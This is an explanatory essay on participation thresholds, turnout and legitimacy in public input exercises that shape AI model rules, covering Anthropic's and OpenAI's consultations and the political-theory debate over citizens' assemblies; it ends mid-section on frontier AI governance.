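# Participation thresholds and legitimacy in public input on AI behaviour

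## What is public input into AI rules, and what is a participation threshold?

Companies that build large language models write down how those models should behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. Both are model rules, meaning written principles that a developer trains or instructs a model to follow. Company staff draft these rules, but both companies have also asked outsiders what they should contain. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people in 19 countries.

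A public input process is any organised way of asking people outside the developer what the AI model's rules should be. A participation threshold is a minimum that the process has to reach before its outcome counts. The minimum may apply to how many people take part, or to how many of them are in favour.

### How written rules reach a model

The rules work mainly through training. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two stages of Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI. First, the model learns from answers that an AI has revised to fit passages of the constitution. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with feedback based on the constitution instead of human ratings. In the version described in Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, a grader model chooses which of two answers to the same prompt better fits a given principle,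 and training pushes the model being trained towards the preferred kind of answer. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests them against it, but their behaviour can still differ from the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a revision of the text, it can teach something the text forbids, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in unintended ways. A member of the public who gets a sentence into the rules has therefore changed what OpenAI aims for, but how much the model changes depends on the training.

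### Four ways of asking

In a sample survey, the organiser chooses the people and writes the questions, and each person answers alone. The organiser may draw names at random from a list or take volunteers until the group has the right mix of ages, sexes and regions. OpenAI's exercise was a survey of the second kind, in which people ranked example answers.

In online deliberation of the kind that Anthropic used, participants do much of the question-writing. The platform was Polis, an open-source web tool described in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021). The organiser posts a short prompt and usually a few "seed" statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements, in fewer than 140 characters, which the software sends out for others to vote on. They cannot reply to one another directly, so "deliberation"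 is a loose term for the process. According to the *FAQ* of The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, about ten people vote for every one who writes.

The software shows statements in a partly random order, favouring those that are new, attract agreement, or help distinguish between camps of opinion. Participants don't have to vote on every statement. The software sorts them into two to five opinion groups based on their votes. The organiser can then find statements that all the groups like by using a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement across groups. The analysis drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that Small and his co-authors call somewhat arbitrary. So even a platform with no turnout rule has a small participation threshold, which applies to each person separately.

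A mini-public is a small group of citizens chosen by lot, and a citizens' assembly is a large mini-public. Members learn about the question, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators, and write recommendations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that 59% of such processes chose their members through a two-stage method called a civic lottery. The organiser invites a large random set of people, then draws the final group from those who accept, so that it resembles the population on chosen demographic traits. The OECD says this gives nearly everyone an equal chance of being invited. People's chances of taking part still differ, because some kinds of people accept more readily than others.

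In an open vote, everyone in the eligible population may take part, and participants are self-selected, meaning that they choose to come forward rather than being picked by the organiser. A referendum is the familiar example, and a developer could hold a similar vote among its users. An open vote needs a list of who may vote. For referendums, the Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) calls for permanent, public and regularly updated registers. A developer's nearest equivalent is its list of accounts, which is a poor substitute because one person can hold several accounts, a family can share one, and people who are affected by the model but never use it are missing.

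### One result, several thresholds

Suppose a developer holds an open vote on a proposed rule. Of 1,000 eligible people, 50 vote, and 30 of those vote in favour. Turnout is 5%, the majority is 60%, and 3% of eligible people voted in favour.

Each of those percentages has its own type of threshold. Under a turnout quorum, the vote counts only if a set share of the eligible population takes part. Under an approval quorum, the proposal passes only if a set share of the whole eligible population votes for it. A supermajority is a required share of the votes cast that is larger than one half, so people who don't vote are left out of the calculation. The levels in the table are illustrative.

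| Threshold | What it requires here | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 votes in favour | Passes, with 30 |
| Supermajority of 60% | 30 votes in favour | Passes exactly |
| Supermajority of two thirds | 34 votes in favour | Fails by 4 votes |
| Turnout quorum of 5% | 50 voters | Passes exactly |
| Turnout quorum of 20% | 200 voters | Fails by 150 voters |
| Approval quorum of 3% | 30 votes in favour | Passes exactly |
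| Approval quorum of 25% | 250 votes in favour | Fails by 220 votes |

Approval equals turnout multiplied by the majority, so in this example it is 5% × 60% = 3%. An approval quorum therefore also sets a minimum turnout. With 50 voters, approval could not have risen above 5% even if all of them had agreed, and a 25% approval quorum cannot be met unless at least 250 people vote. A turnout quorum counts all votes, whether for or against. If 200 people had voted and 101 had been in favour, the proposal would have met a 20% turnout quorum and won its majority with the support of about a tenth of the eligible population.

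Polis has a "pass" button, and referendums often allow a blank vote, so someone has to decide whether these votes belong in the total. That decision can determine whether a proposal meets its threshold. Suppose a proposed AI rule needs two-thirds support, and of 50 people, 30 vote in favour, 12 vote against and 8 pass. Support is 60% if passes are included in the total, which is too low, but 71% if they are excluded, which is enough.

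The other complication is the multiple majority, which requires a majority of all voters plus a majority in a certain number of regions or other units. Suppose 35 of the 50 voters live in the north, where 26 are in favour, and 15 live in the south, where 4 are. The proposal still has 60% support overall, but it would fail under a rule that required a majority in both regions, because only about a quarter of southern voters support it.

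### Turnout when the organiser recruits the participants

Every turnout figure needs a denominator, and many public input processes don't have a sensible one. Suppose the developer in the example drops the open vote and pays a survey company to recruit 25 men and 25 women, with a set number from each age band and region. The company accepts volunteers until every place is filled. Dividing 50 by 1,000 still gives 5%, but that figure reflects how many people the developer paid for. It would be the same if ten times as many people had wanted to join.

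OPRE (2024), the research office of a US federal agency for children and families, points out that a nonprobability sample, one chosen without random selection, has no sampling frame (the list from which a random sample is drawn). Each person's chance of being included is unknown and cannot be worked out afterwards. NORC (2016), an American survey research organisation, says that the standard response rates suit panels recruited at random, but not all of them apply to panels of volunteers. For volunteers, almost the only rate an organiser can calculate is the share of people starting a survey who finish it.

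Four counts are more useful here than a turnout percentage: how many people the organiser invited, how many accepted, how many finished, and how many votes each item received.

The numbers of invitations and acceptances show how much room there was for self-selection. For a citizens' panel on transport in Brussels, the organisers invited 8,000 residents at random. Of these, 377 accepted, and a second draw picked 40. The acceptance rate was 4.7%, very near the turnout in the invented vote, and it raises the same worry about everyone who stayed away. Balancing the final 40 by age or district corrects for those traits, but not for whatever else made one resident in twenty accept, unless the organisers balanced on that too. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, list low acceptance rates and small sample size among four basic obstacles to the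 claim that mini-publics represent the population.

Screening should be considered along with the invitations because it changes who is eligible. Anthropic's exercise, for instance, admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, so its results reflect the views of that part of the American public.

Most reports use the number of people who finished as their headline figure, which can overstate participation when nobody answers everything. The 1,002 participants in the study by Huang and colleagues cast 34 votes each on average, spread over hundreds of statements, so far fewer than 1,002 people judged a typical statement. The sample for measuring public support for a particular rule is the votes on that rule, rather than the total number of participants.

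### What a passed threshold is supposed to give

People who ask for a threshold usually want it to make the outcome legitimate, a word with two senses that are easily confused. An outcome has normative legitimacy if it has a good claim to be followed. Beltoft and her co-authors take a demanding view of this from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which a norm is legitimate only insofar as everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. An outcome has perceived legitimacy if people believe it has a good claim to be followed. A survey can show whether people believe this, but not whether they are right, since they may be satisfied with a badly run vote or unimpressed by a careful assembly.

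Arguments about model rules often blur two meanings of legitimacy, whether the public would be justified in accepting the rules and whether it is willing to accept them. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that Anthropic presents its constitution as more legitimate than it is. This objection is normative, so a poll showing that users are content would not answer it. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey, but worries that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. That could mean either that the public would be less justified in accepting the result or that it would be less willing to.

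The developer's obligation to act on the result also matters. A developer must carry out a binding result but at most has to consider an advisory one. The Council of Europe also recognises an intermediate form, a consultative referendum that obliges the government to put a draft before parliament but leaves parliament free to reject it. Citizens' assemblies are mostly advisory. In the OECD's outline of the process, the public authority considers the recommendations and answers each one with reasons. OpenAI also treated its survey as advisory, adopting some of the proposed changes and setting others aside after internal review.

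In a binding vote, a participation threshold determines whether the result can take effect. If the vote falls short, the status quo stays in force, which for model rules is normally the text that the developer has already written. A developer that sets a 20% turnout quorum for its users therefore decides alone how hard it will be for them to overrule its draft. This is an old problem in constitutional theory. As Beltoft and colleagues put it, following the political theorist Jon Elster, the authority that would legitimate a founding process cannot exist before the founding. Advice has no binding effect that depends on a threshold. The developer can learn something from 30 people in favour and 20 who are not, whatever share of the eligible population they make up, and the numbers affect how much weight the advice deserves.

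The vote in the example has a 5% turnout, a 60% majority and 3% approval. A recruited panel would instead have counts of invitations, acceptances, completions and votes per item. Which of these numbers, if any, determines whether the result has authority over model rules?

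## How many people have taken part in AI developers' public input exercises?

Most of the published exercises had between about 450 and 1,600 participants. Developers report adopting some of this input, though outsiders can rarely trace a participant's answer to a sentence in the model rules. No developer is known to have announced a required turnout, quorum or majority in advance.

Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public consultations about technology. Huang and colleagues turned the votes into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it. That June the same non-profit had run a pilot with OpenAI to find out which AI risks most concerned the US public. Andresen (2023) describes the pilot in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* but doesn't say how many people took part.

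OpenAI then paid outsiders to try out methods of gathering public input. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports grants of $100,000 to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, who don't count as participants because they wanted to organise exercises. One of the ten teams, Konya, Schirch and colleagues, drafted guidelines for AI assistants with members of the US public, in separate runs on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023).

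OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec followed in August 2025. An earlier OpenAI post had mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, who may be the same people who took the survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released more data from the survey and reported a follow-up with 982 people. In the most recent exercise, from Google DeepMind, 746 people tried out AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*).

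Meta has held Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which people discuss a subject in small online groups and answer a survey before and after. Its forum on generative AI in October 2023 had about 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Organisations other than AI developers have also run public input exercises. Taiwan's digital ministry held an "alignment assembly" in March 2024 on using AI to keep online information trustworthy. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people took part. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, which ask about 1,000 people per round, in dozens of countries, what they want from AI.

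| Exercise | Who could take part | Participants | What each person did | How input became text | What the developer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | US adults familiar with generative AI | 1,002 | 34 to 38 votes on average | Researchers merged and reworded the top-scoring statements | Nothing at first; later one principle for Claude 3 |
| Konya and colleagues, 2023, three runs | US members of a paid online panel | 1,500, 1,600 and 1,600 | One online dialogue | AI drafted clauses; organisers, experts and the public revised them | No adoption reported |
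| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | People in four countries | About 1,500 | Group discussions and two surveys | Survey results, with no drafted rules | Advisory |
| Taiwan's alignment assembly, 2024 | People who received a random text message | About 450 | Online group discussions | Recommendations | Advice to a government |
| Global Dialogues | People in dozens of countries | About 1,000 per round | An online survey | Survey results, with no drafted rules | Advisory |
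| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | English readers in 19 countries | About 1,000 | 5 to 20 prompts | Researchers and an AI model proposed changes | Some of the changes |
| Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up, 2026 | Earlier participants and newcomers | 982 | Up to 20 prompts | A test of criteria, with no new rules | Nothing |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2026 | Recruited study participants | 746 | Three budgeting tasks | AI wrote each budget | Nothing; a test of method |

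### Who could take part

Anthropic hired the survey company PureSpectrum to find US adults whose mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions matched the country's. PureSpectrum's tools did not track race, so the organisers could not balance the sample by race. Volunteers then had to pass the screening on familiarity with generative AI. Huang and colleagues added it because people in unscreened pilots had submitted off-topic or nonsensical statements.

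The paper assumes that the screening wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That argument is weak, because many of those people would not have read and talked about generative AI recently enough to pass, so the eligible population was probably much smaller than 58% of adults. Neither the paper nor Anthropic's blog post gives the number who failed, so readers can't work out what share of the people approached took part.

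Konya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel for paid studies, matched them to the US census and paid them $12 to $15 an hour. Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000, which helps explain why developers and researchers like this way of recruiting. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting this way limits the exercise to people who are online and comfortable with technology.

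OpenAI's survey reached more countries, but about a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as one source of selection bias, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

Some teams in the grant programme found that people recruited online leaned towards optimism about AI, and that optimists were also more enthusiastic about how AI models behaved. This self-selection skews the opinions that the organiser wants to measure, and balancing a panel by age or region doesn't remove it.

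The follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues partly tests whether one group's preferences carry over to another. In it, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries ranked fresh responses to 140 of the survey's prompts. The criteria from the first study identified the preferred response in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, and this held for both new and returning participants. The first group's preferences therefore carried over modestly to new people, but these people had also volunteered, so the result doesn't show what people who never join such studies would have said.

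### How many people judged each rule

In Anthropic's exercise, participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation:

38,252 ÷ 275 ≈ 139

An average statement therefore had about 139 votes, from roughly one participant in seven.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 participants is 38. The total may include votes from people the organisers later removed as invalid participants, in which case about 1,125 people voted. Or someone may have divided the total by the 1,127 statements submitted instead of by the number of participants, which also gives 34. If 34 is the right average for the 1,002 participants, they cast about 34,000 votes, or an average of 124 per statement. The average per statement would be even lower if some of those votes went to statements that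 moderators later removed. Anthropic has released the data from before and after cleaning, so anyone can count the votes on a given statement. Some statements will have well above or below the average number of votes, because Polis shows some more often than others.

Polis identified two opinion groups, and statements were selected using group-aware consensus. If the groups had been equal in size and equally active, about 70 people in each would have judged an average statement.

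This is a respectable number for a Polis conversation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) compared 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median conversation had 78.9 votes per statement and 32.5 votes per participant. Anthropic's participants voted about as much as usual, but there were fewer statements per participant. Moderation made a large difference, because the same number of votes spread over all 1,127 statements would have averaged only 34 per statement.

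The software can also handle far more people. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, run in 2018 by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had 33,547 participants, more than all the developers' exercises in the table combined. However, these participants were supporters who had volunteered to say what the movement should stand for.

In the process that Konya and colleagues designed, the number of people who judged each item varied by stage. In each run, participants wrote around 5,000 responses and cast nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 per response. Software then estimated how everyone else would have voted. For the last stage of each run, the organisers recruited 1,000 people to vote on every clause of the finished text, and about 90% of them completed their session. This is the only developer-funded exercise in the table in which the number of people who judged each rule came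 near the headline figure.

OpenAI's survey spread its participants more thinly. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts, with an average of 16.7 people per prompt and about 16 prompts per person. Seventeen people is very few for deciding how a model should answer a question about, say, universal basic income. But OpenAI pooled prompts that related to the same section of the Model Spec, so its conclusions about a section drew on many more people.

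Participants could also write their own criteria for a good response. Nobody else saw these, so each had only one rating, from its author. When Hitzig and colleagues combined all the criteria into a score, they multiplied each one's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. With the same average rating, a criterion that 16 people had rated counted only twice as much as one that a single person had written and rated. This keeps unusual ideas from disappearing among the criteria that everyone saw, but it also means that a criterion's weight increases slowly as participants are added.

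In the Google DeepMind study, each discussion involved one participant, who either spoke directly or had an AI agent speak for them, and four agents playing other people, so no two participants deliberated together. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 deliberations with only simulated participants. If a developer reported "thousands of deliberations" from a system like this, that number would not measure public participation.

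Those simulations also showed that agents had more influence over the group's budget when their instructions called for longer messages or less cooperation, and when they spoke later. Two people with one agent each might therefore have quite unequal influence, which a count of participants would not show.

### From answers to written rules

Anthropic's participants submitted just over one statement each on average. Before submitting, they had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submissions, using criteria set beforehand, and kept about a quarter of them. It removed duplicates, offensive or unintelligible statements, and requests that training on a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Moderators reworded some statements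 so that they could keep them.

Researchers ranked the remaining 275 statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list, to a score of 0.723, until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged statements that overlapped and rephrased each one as an instruction to choose one response over another, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

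Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* compares the resulting 75 principles with the company's 58. About half the ideas overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Participants voted on the original statements but not on the 75 principles. A principle that combines three statements therefore has no vote total, and someone who agreed with one of those statements may not have agreed with the combination.

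Konya and colleagues put the finished text to a vote. Their software first identified responses with support in every demographic group, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. The organisers chose which clauses to keep, experts from the organisers' personal networks suggested revisions, and a second group of participants commented on the draft. In the final votes, support was 75% for the guidelines on medical advice, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars and conflicts. Support was at least 70% in every demographic group they measured.

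Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. Three of the eleven clauses on medical advice had less than two-thirds support, including one on sharing scientific knowledge without giving a diagnosis. They stayed in the text because the vote was used only to measure support.

OpenAI's participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not judge the wording of any rule or read the Model Spec as part of the task. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

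The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, so it is not an approval rate for the Spec, and a different model might have produced a different result. OpenAI also points out that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences. It may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, independently of the Spec.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs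 of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

### What the developers adopted

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and age. Both models answered opinion surveys more like liberals than conservatives, and the public constitution made no measurable difference to this.

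Human raters found the models about equally helpful. In the paper, Anthropic's version led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely statistically significant. Huang and colleagues had reported no significant difference in their earlier blog post. None of these tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution, so they are better evidence that public input did no great damage than that the public got the behaviour it asked for.

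The public model was a research model. When Anthropic announced the results in October 2023, Claude still relied on the constitution that employees had put together. In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding one principle from this research, which encourages respect for disability rights. That principle, one out of 75, is the clearest known case of an idea from Anthropic's participants reaching a released product.

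Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026. The acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) list several Claude models among the authors and thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, but they don't credit any public input exercise.

The public constitution has been used more outside the company than inside it. The law article *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) treats it as proof that participatory constitution-making for AI is technically feasible. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests models against its 75 principles, on the grounds that they express the preferences of a representative US public. Given the screening, this overstates how representative the principles are.

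OpenAI has reported more adoption, though mostly in general terms. It said it would make some of the changes to its Model Spec that came out of its 2025 survey, deferred others, and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. In its review, OpenAI also considered risks that participants had not been asked to think about, such as large-scale manipulation. In March 2026 it wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, its name for this line of work.

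OpenAI's January 2024 report on the grants announced a new team to build on the prototypes, but it did not say that the company would adopt any group's guidelines. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a commentary on the programme, describes the hopes that public participation would make AI more democratic and that AI would make participation cheaper to organise on a large scale. Konya and colleagues' three runs support the second hope. The evidence for the first is thinner, because participation changes a model only if the developer uses the results.

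Many of the grant teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Participants in Konya and colleagues' dialogues seemed to expect this, since average support for a clause on updating the guidelines regularly was 85%. The results of a single round with 1,000 people may therefore go out of date before the developer has finished training a model on them.

### Whether anyone set a threshold in advance

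The organisers set some requirements for individual contributions beforehand. Anthropic had moderation criteria and required at least 30 votes from anyone who wanted to write a statement, and OpenAI had participants review at least five prompts. Recruitment targets, such as the 1,000 people for each of Konya and colleagues' final votes, determined when to stop recruiting but not how much support a rule needed.

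Anthropic's consensus cut-off comes closest to a real threshold, because it determined which statements went into the public constitution. But Anthropic based the number on the length of its existing constitution. If that document had contained 60 ideas instead of 95, the cut-off would have been higher even if participants' opinions had been the same. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold.

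A pass mark might have made little difference to Konya and colleagues' guidelines, since 75% support would satisfy most majority rules. A result of 55% would have been harder to deal with, because the organisers had not said whether that would be enough. They, or a developer using their guidelines, would have had to decide after seeing the vote.

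## Why should the number of participants matter to legitimacy?

Whether 55% support would have been enough for a set of guidelines depends on the reason for counting supporters. Four common reasons are that a large number may show that people authorised a rule, show the organiser what they want, prevent a small faction from deciding for everyone, or suggest that everyone had a fair chance to take part. These reasons support different kinds of threshold, and the last doesn't support any turnout figure.

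In one hypothetical case, a developer notifies all of its one million users about a vote on a proposed model rule. Only 20,000 vote, a turnout of 2%, and 12,000 of them support the rule. In another, the developer draws 1,000 users at random, all of them accept, and 600 support the rule after discussing it. The majority is 60% in both cases, but in the second, the other 999,000 users never agreed to let the panel decide.

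### Authorisation

According to the argument from authorisation, nobody should have to live under a rule they had no part in approving. Large groups almost never agree unanimously, so other members' approval has to be able to substitute for a person's own, and it can do so only if enough members approve. The argument therefore supports a high turnout quorum or, more directly, an approval quorum.

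Both cases fail badly. Only 1.2% of users approved the rule in the open vote, and 0.06% did so on the panel.

Taken this strictly, though, the argument would also make most elections illegitimate. Governments often take office with the votes of well under half the adults they govern, and people who didn't vote still have to obey them. In a more plausible version, people authorise a procedure instead of each decision. If most users had agreed that a random panel should settle disputed rules, the panel's decision could bind them even though only 1,000 people took part. The high threshold would then apply to the vote that set up the panel.

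In her book *Open Democracy*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes lawmaking by randomly selected assemblies. In a symposium on the book, she wrote that the system would also need mass referendums to be legitimate. She was unsure how often to hold them, but wanted citizens to be able to start one by collecting signatures.

Accepting a developer's terms of service is a much weaker form of authorisation. People have to accept the terms to get the product, and they can't negotiate the wording.

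### Evidence

The argument from evidence starts from the premise that model rules should match what the population wants, and a developer can use votes to find out what that is. Votes are good evidence if the people who cast them resemble the people who didn't. This supports a standard of representativeness. Turnout matters only because low turnout suggests that the voters may be unusual.

In the 2% vote, that warning is serious. Suppose the 980,000 users who stayed away were slightly against the rule, with 49% in favour. Support among all users would then be:

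(2% × 60%) + (98% × 49%) ≈ 49.2%

The rule would have won the vote by 20 percentage points while most users opposed it.

Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation through chatbots, but she accepts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a text based on input from a "massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. She also describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic's AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. That is about 80 times as many people as helped write the public constitution, but all of them already used Claude, so Anthropic can't learn from their answers what everyone else wants.

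This argument strongly favors the invented panel, because a random sample without refusals is about the best evidence there is. How large the sample needs to be is a separate question. Real panels provide weaker evidence. In the symposium, the political scientist Christopher Achen points out that 80% of those drawn for Iceland's assembly refused, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. Well-educated people had more than double their proportionate share of the seats in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Landemore replies that quotas, payment and childcare reduce the problem, and that elected parliaments are far less representative. A developer's staff are probably also far less representative than these panels.

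Even perfect evidence of what people want doesn't give anyone the right to decide. An accurate opinion poll the day before an election doesn't replace the election. If 60% of a random sample want a rule, the developer has a good reason to adopt it, but that doesn't give the sample authority over the other users.

### Protection against factions

Rules for an AI model's behaviour apply to everyone who uses the model. People with strong feelings about a rule are more likely to vote on it, so when turnout is low, a small organised group can win. If it is wrong for such a group to impose its preferences on everyone, the process needs a minimum number of votes.

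The 2% vote shows how easily a small group can capture a vote when turnout is low. The rule won by 4,000 votes, so 4,001 more opponents, or 0.4% of all users, would have defeated it. If half of the users had voted and split the same way, the rule would have won by 100,000 votes, and reversing the result would have taken opposing votes from another 10% of users.

On this argument, the best safeguard is a minimum number of votes in favour. With a minimum of 50,000, no group smaller than that could change the rules by itself. A minimum for total votes is weaker, because people who vote against a change also help the faction behind it reach the minimum. Neither minimum protects against a faction that likes the existing rules, since a failed vote leaves them in place.

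The right minimum depends on how large an organised group is likely to be. A campaign with 5,000 supporters doesn't get larger when the developer grows from one million users to a billion. The argument therefore supports an absolute number rather than a fixed percentage of users. The developer should raise that number if it has reason to expect larger campaigns or thousands of fake accounts.

A random panel makes capture harder because activists can't invite themselves. Achen warns that this protection depends on who accepts the invitation. If most people usually decline, angry citizens may accept in unusually large numbers during hard times.

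In some designs, a deliberative committee reviews the public's proposals before the text is changed. Beltoft and colleagues simulated this process for an AI constitution. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people with good intentions held 75% of the committee's seats. The simulation doesn't show how to solve the hard problem of finding those people.

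### A fair opportunity to take part

The last of the four arguments is that everyone should have an equal chance to influence rules that apply to them, but nobody has a duty to use it. People who had a real chance and didn't take it therefore have no grounds to complain about being left out. This argument supports requirements on notice, languages, accessibility and time to vote. A turnout figure would be useful only as a sign that one of these requirements hadn't been met.

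The political theorist Daniela Cammack defends this idea in the same symposium, using ancient Athens as her example. A typical Athenian assembly drew about a fifth of the citizens, yet Athenians regarded it as acting on behalf of the whole community. Cammack argues that we can infer that absent people were comfortable with others deciding, but only if everyone who wanted to take part could have.

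The 2% vote may therefore be legitimate, depending on why the other 98% of users didn't vote. Austrup and Bech-Pedersen (2022), in *Reflective Realism*, argue that people's unwillingness to participate doesn't automatically justify a system that does without them, because their reasons matter. Users may have been content with either outcome, deleted the email unread, or expected the company to ignore the result. The developer could learn more by asking a random sample of non-voters than by comparing 2% with a quorum.

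The random panel does worse here, even though everyone had the same chance of selection. A user who cared deeply about the rule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a seat and no way to improve it. Rotating the seats, a common answer from defenders of selection by lot, gives people a turn in a small city but not among a million users. With one panel of 1,000 each year, a user would wait 1,000 years on average. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore, which would make the average wait a million years.

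### Does a panel ask everyone else to obey blindly?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the best-known case against letting mini-publics decide. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under as their own. They therefore need reasons they can accept, and a good decision by someone else isn't enough.

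Supporters of mini-publics describe them as a mirror, because random selection makes the members resemble the population, and a filter, because deliberation turns the members' raw opinions into considered ones. Lafont argues that neither feature justifies giving mini-publics the power to decide.

If better decisions are the goal, there is no obvious reason to prefer a cross-section of the public. Experts might decide better, and so might a panel that excluded biased people, as courts do when they select juries. The same reasoning would count against letting ordinary people vote in elections, since voters aren't screened for expertise or bias.

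If a panel is meant to resemble the public, disagreement among its members is a problem. Suppose a panel splits 60 to 40. Someone outside it can't assume that they would have joined the majority, because the minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Lafont compares this to trusting both Oxfam and the Chamber of Commerce on poverty. People can sensibly defer to an organisation that shares their values, but a representative panel has members with conflicting values. Deliberation also changes the members' views but not everyone else's, so the more effective the deliberation, the less the panel resembles the public. Lafont calls it usurpation to present the panel's conclusion as the people's voice.

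One reply is that deference isn't blind if citizens keep some control. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog that supports selection by lot, quotes Lafont saying so. On its reading, her real objection is that citizens would have no vote, and so no power, however well informed they were. The post proposes giving each voter about five ballots to nominate fellow citizens, then holding a lottery that favours those with the most nominations, up to a limit. This would restore some authorisation but make the panel less representative, because well-known people would receive more nominations.

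Landemore's referendums are another form of control, although she defended them in reply to other critics. Lafont had already objected that voters who haven't followed the panel's deliberations will judge its proposal on their raw opinions, which loses much of the benefit of deliberating. Achen says that voters have typically rejected assembly proposals when publicity was adequate and turnout was normal. Landemore's best counterexample is Ireland, where constitutional changes on marriage and abortion followed citizens' assemblies. Achen responds that polls already showed majorities for both changes, and Landemore answers that politicians had been unwilling to act on those majorities without the assemblies.

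Landemore also compares assemblies with criminal juries, which decide serious matters without answering to voters. The legal scholar Ethan Leib, another contributor to the symposium, draws a different lesson from the comparison, because juries work inside courts, where judges supervise them and the question is usually narrow. A developer's panel would have no such institution unless someone built one.

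In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont compares the idea of "citizen-representatives" with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. She also distinguishes political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference. This distinction matters for a developer because publishing a panel's evidence and debates would inform other users without giving them more power.

Lafont's objection seems right about binding panels that nobody authorised. It has less force when a panel would replace company staff in making a decision, since users would be deferring to strangers either way. She also welcomes advisory uses of panels. For example, a minority whose view wins over a representative panel can use the result to challenge the majority and reopen the debate. A developer can support that without setting any threshold.

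### A citizens' assembly on frontier AI

Landemore has argued for citizen selection in AI governance since at least 2023, when she wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. She and Tang returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, shortly after Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that AI development should slow down. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't slow it down alone, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would take the lead.

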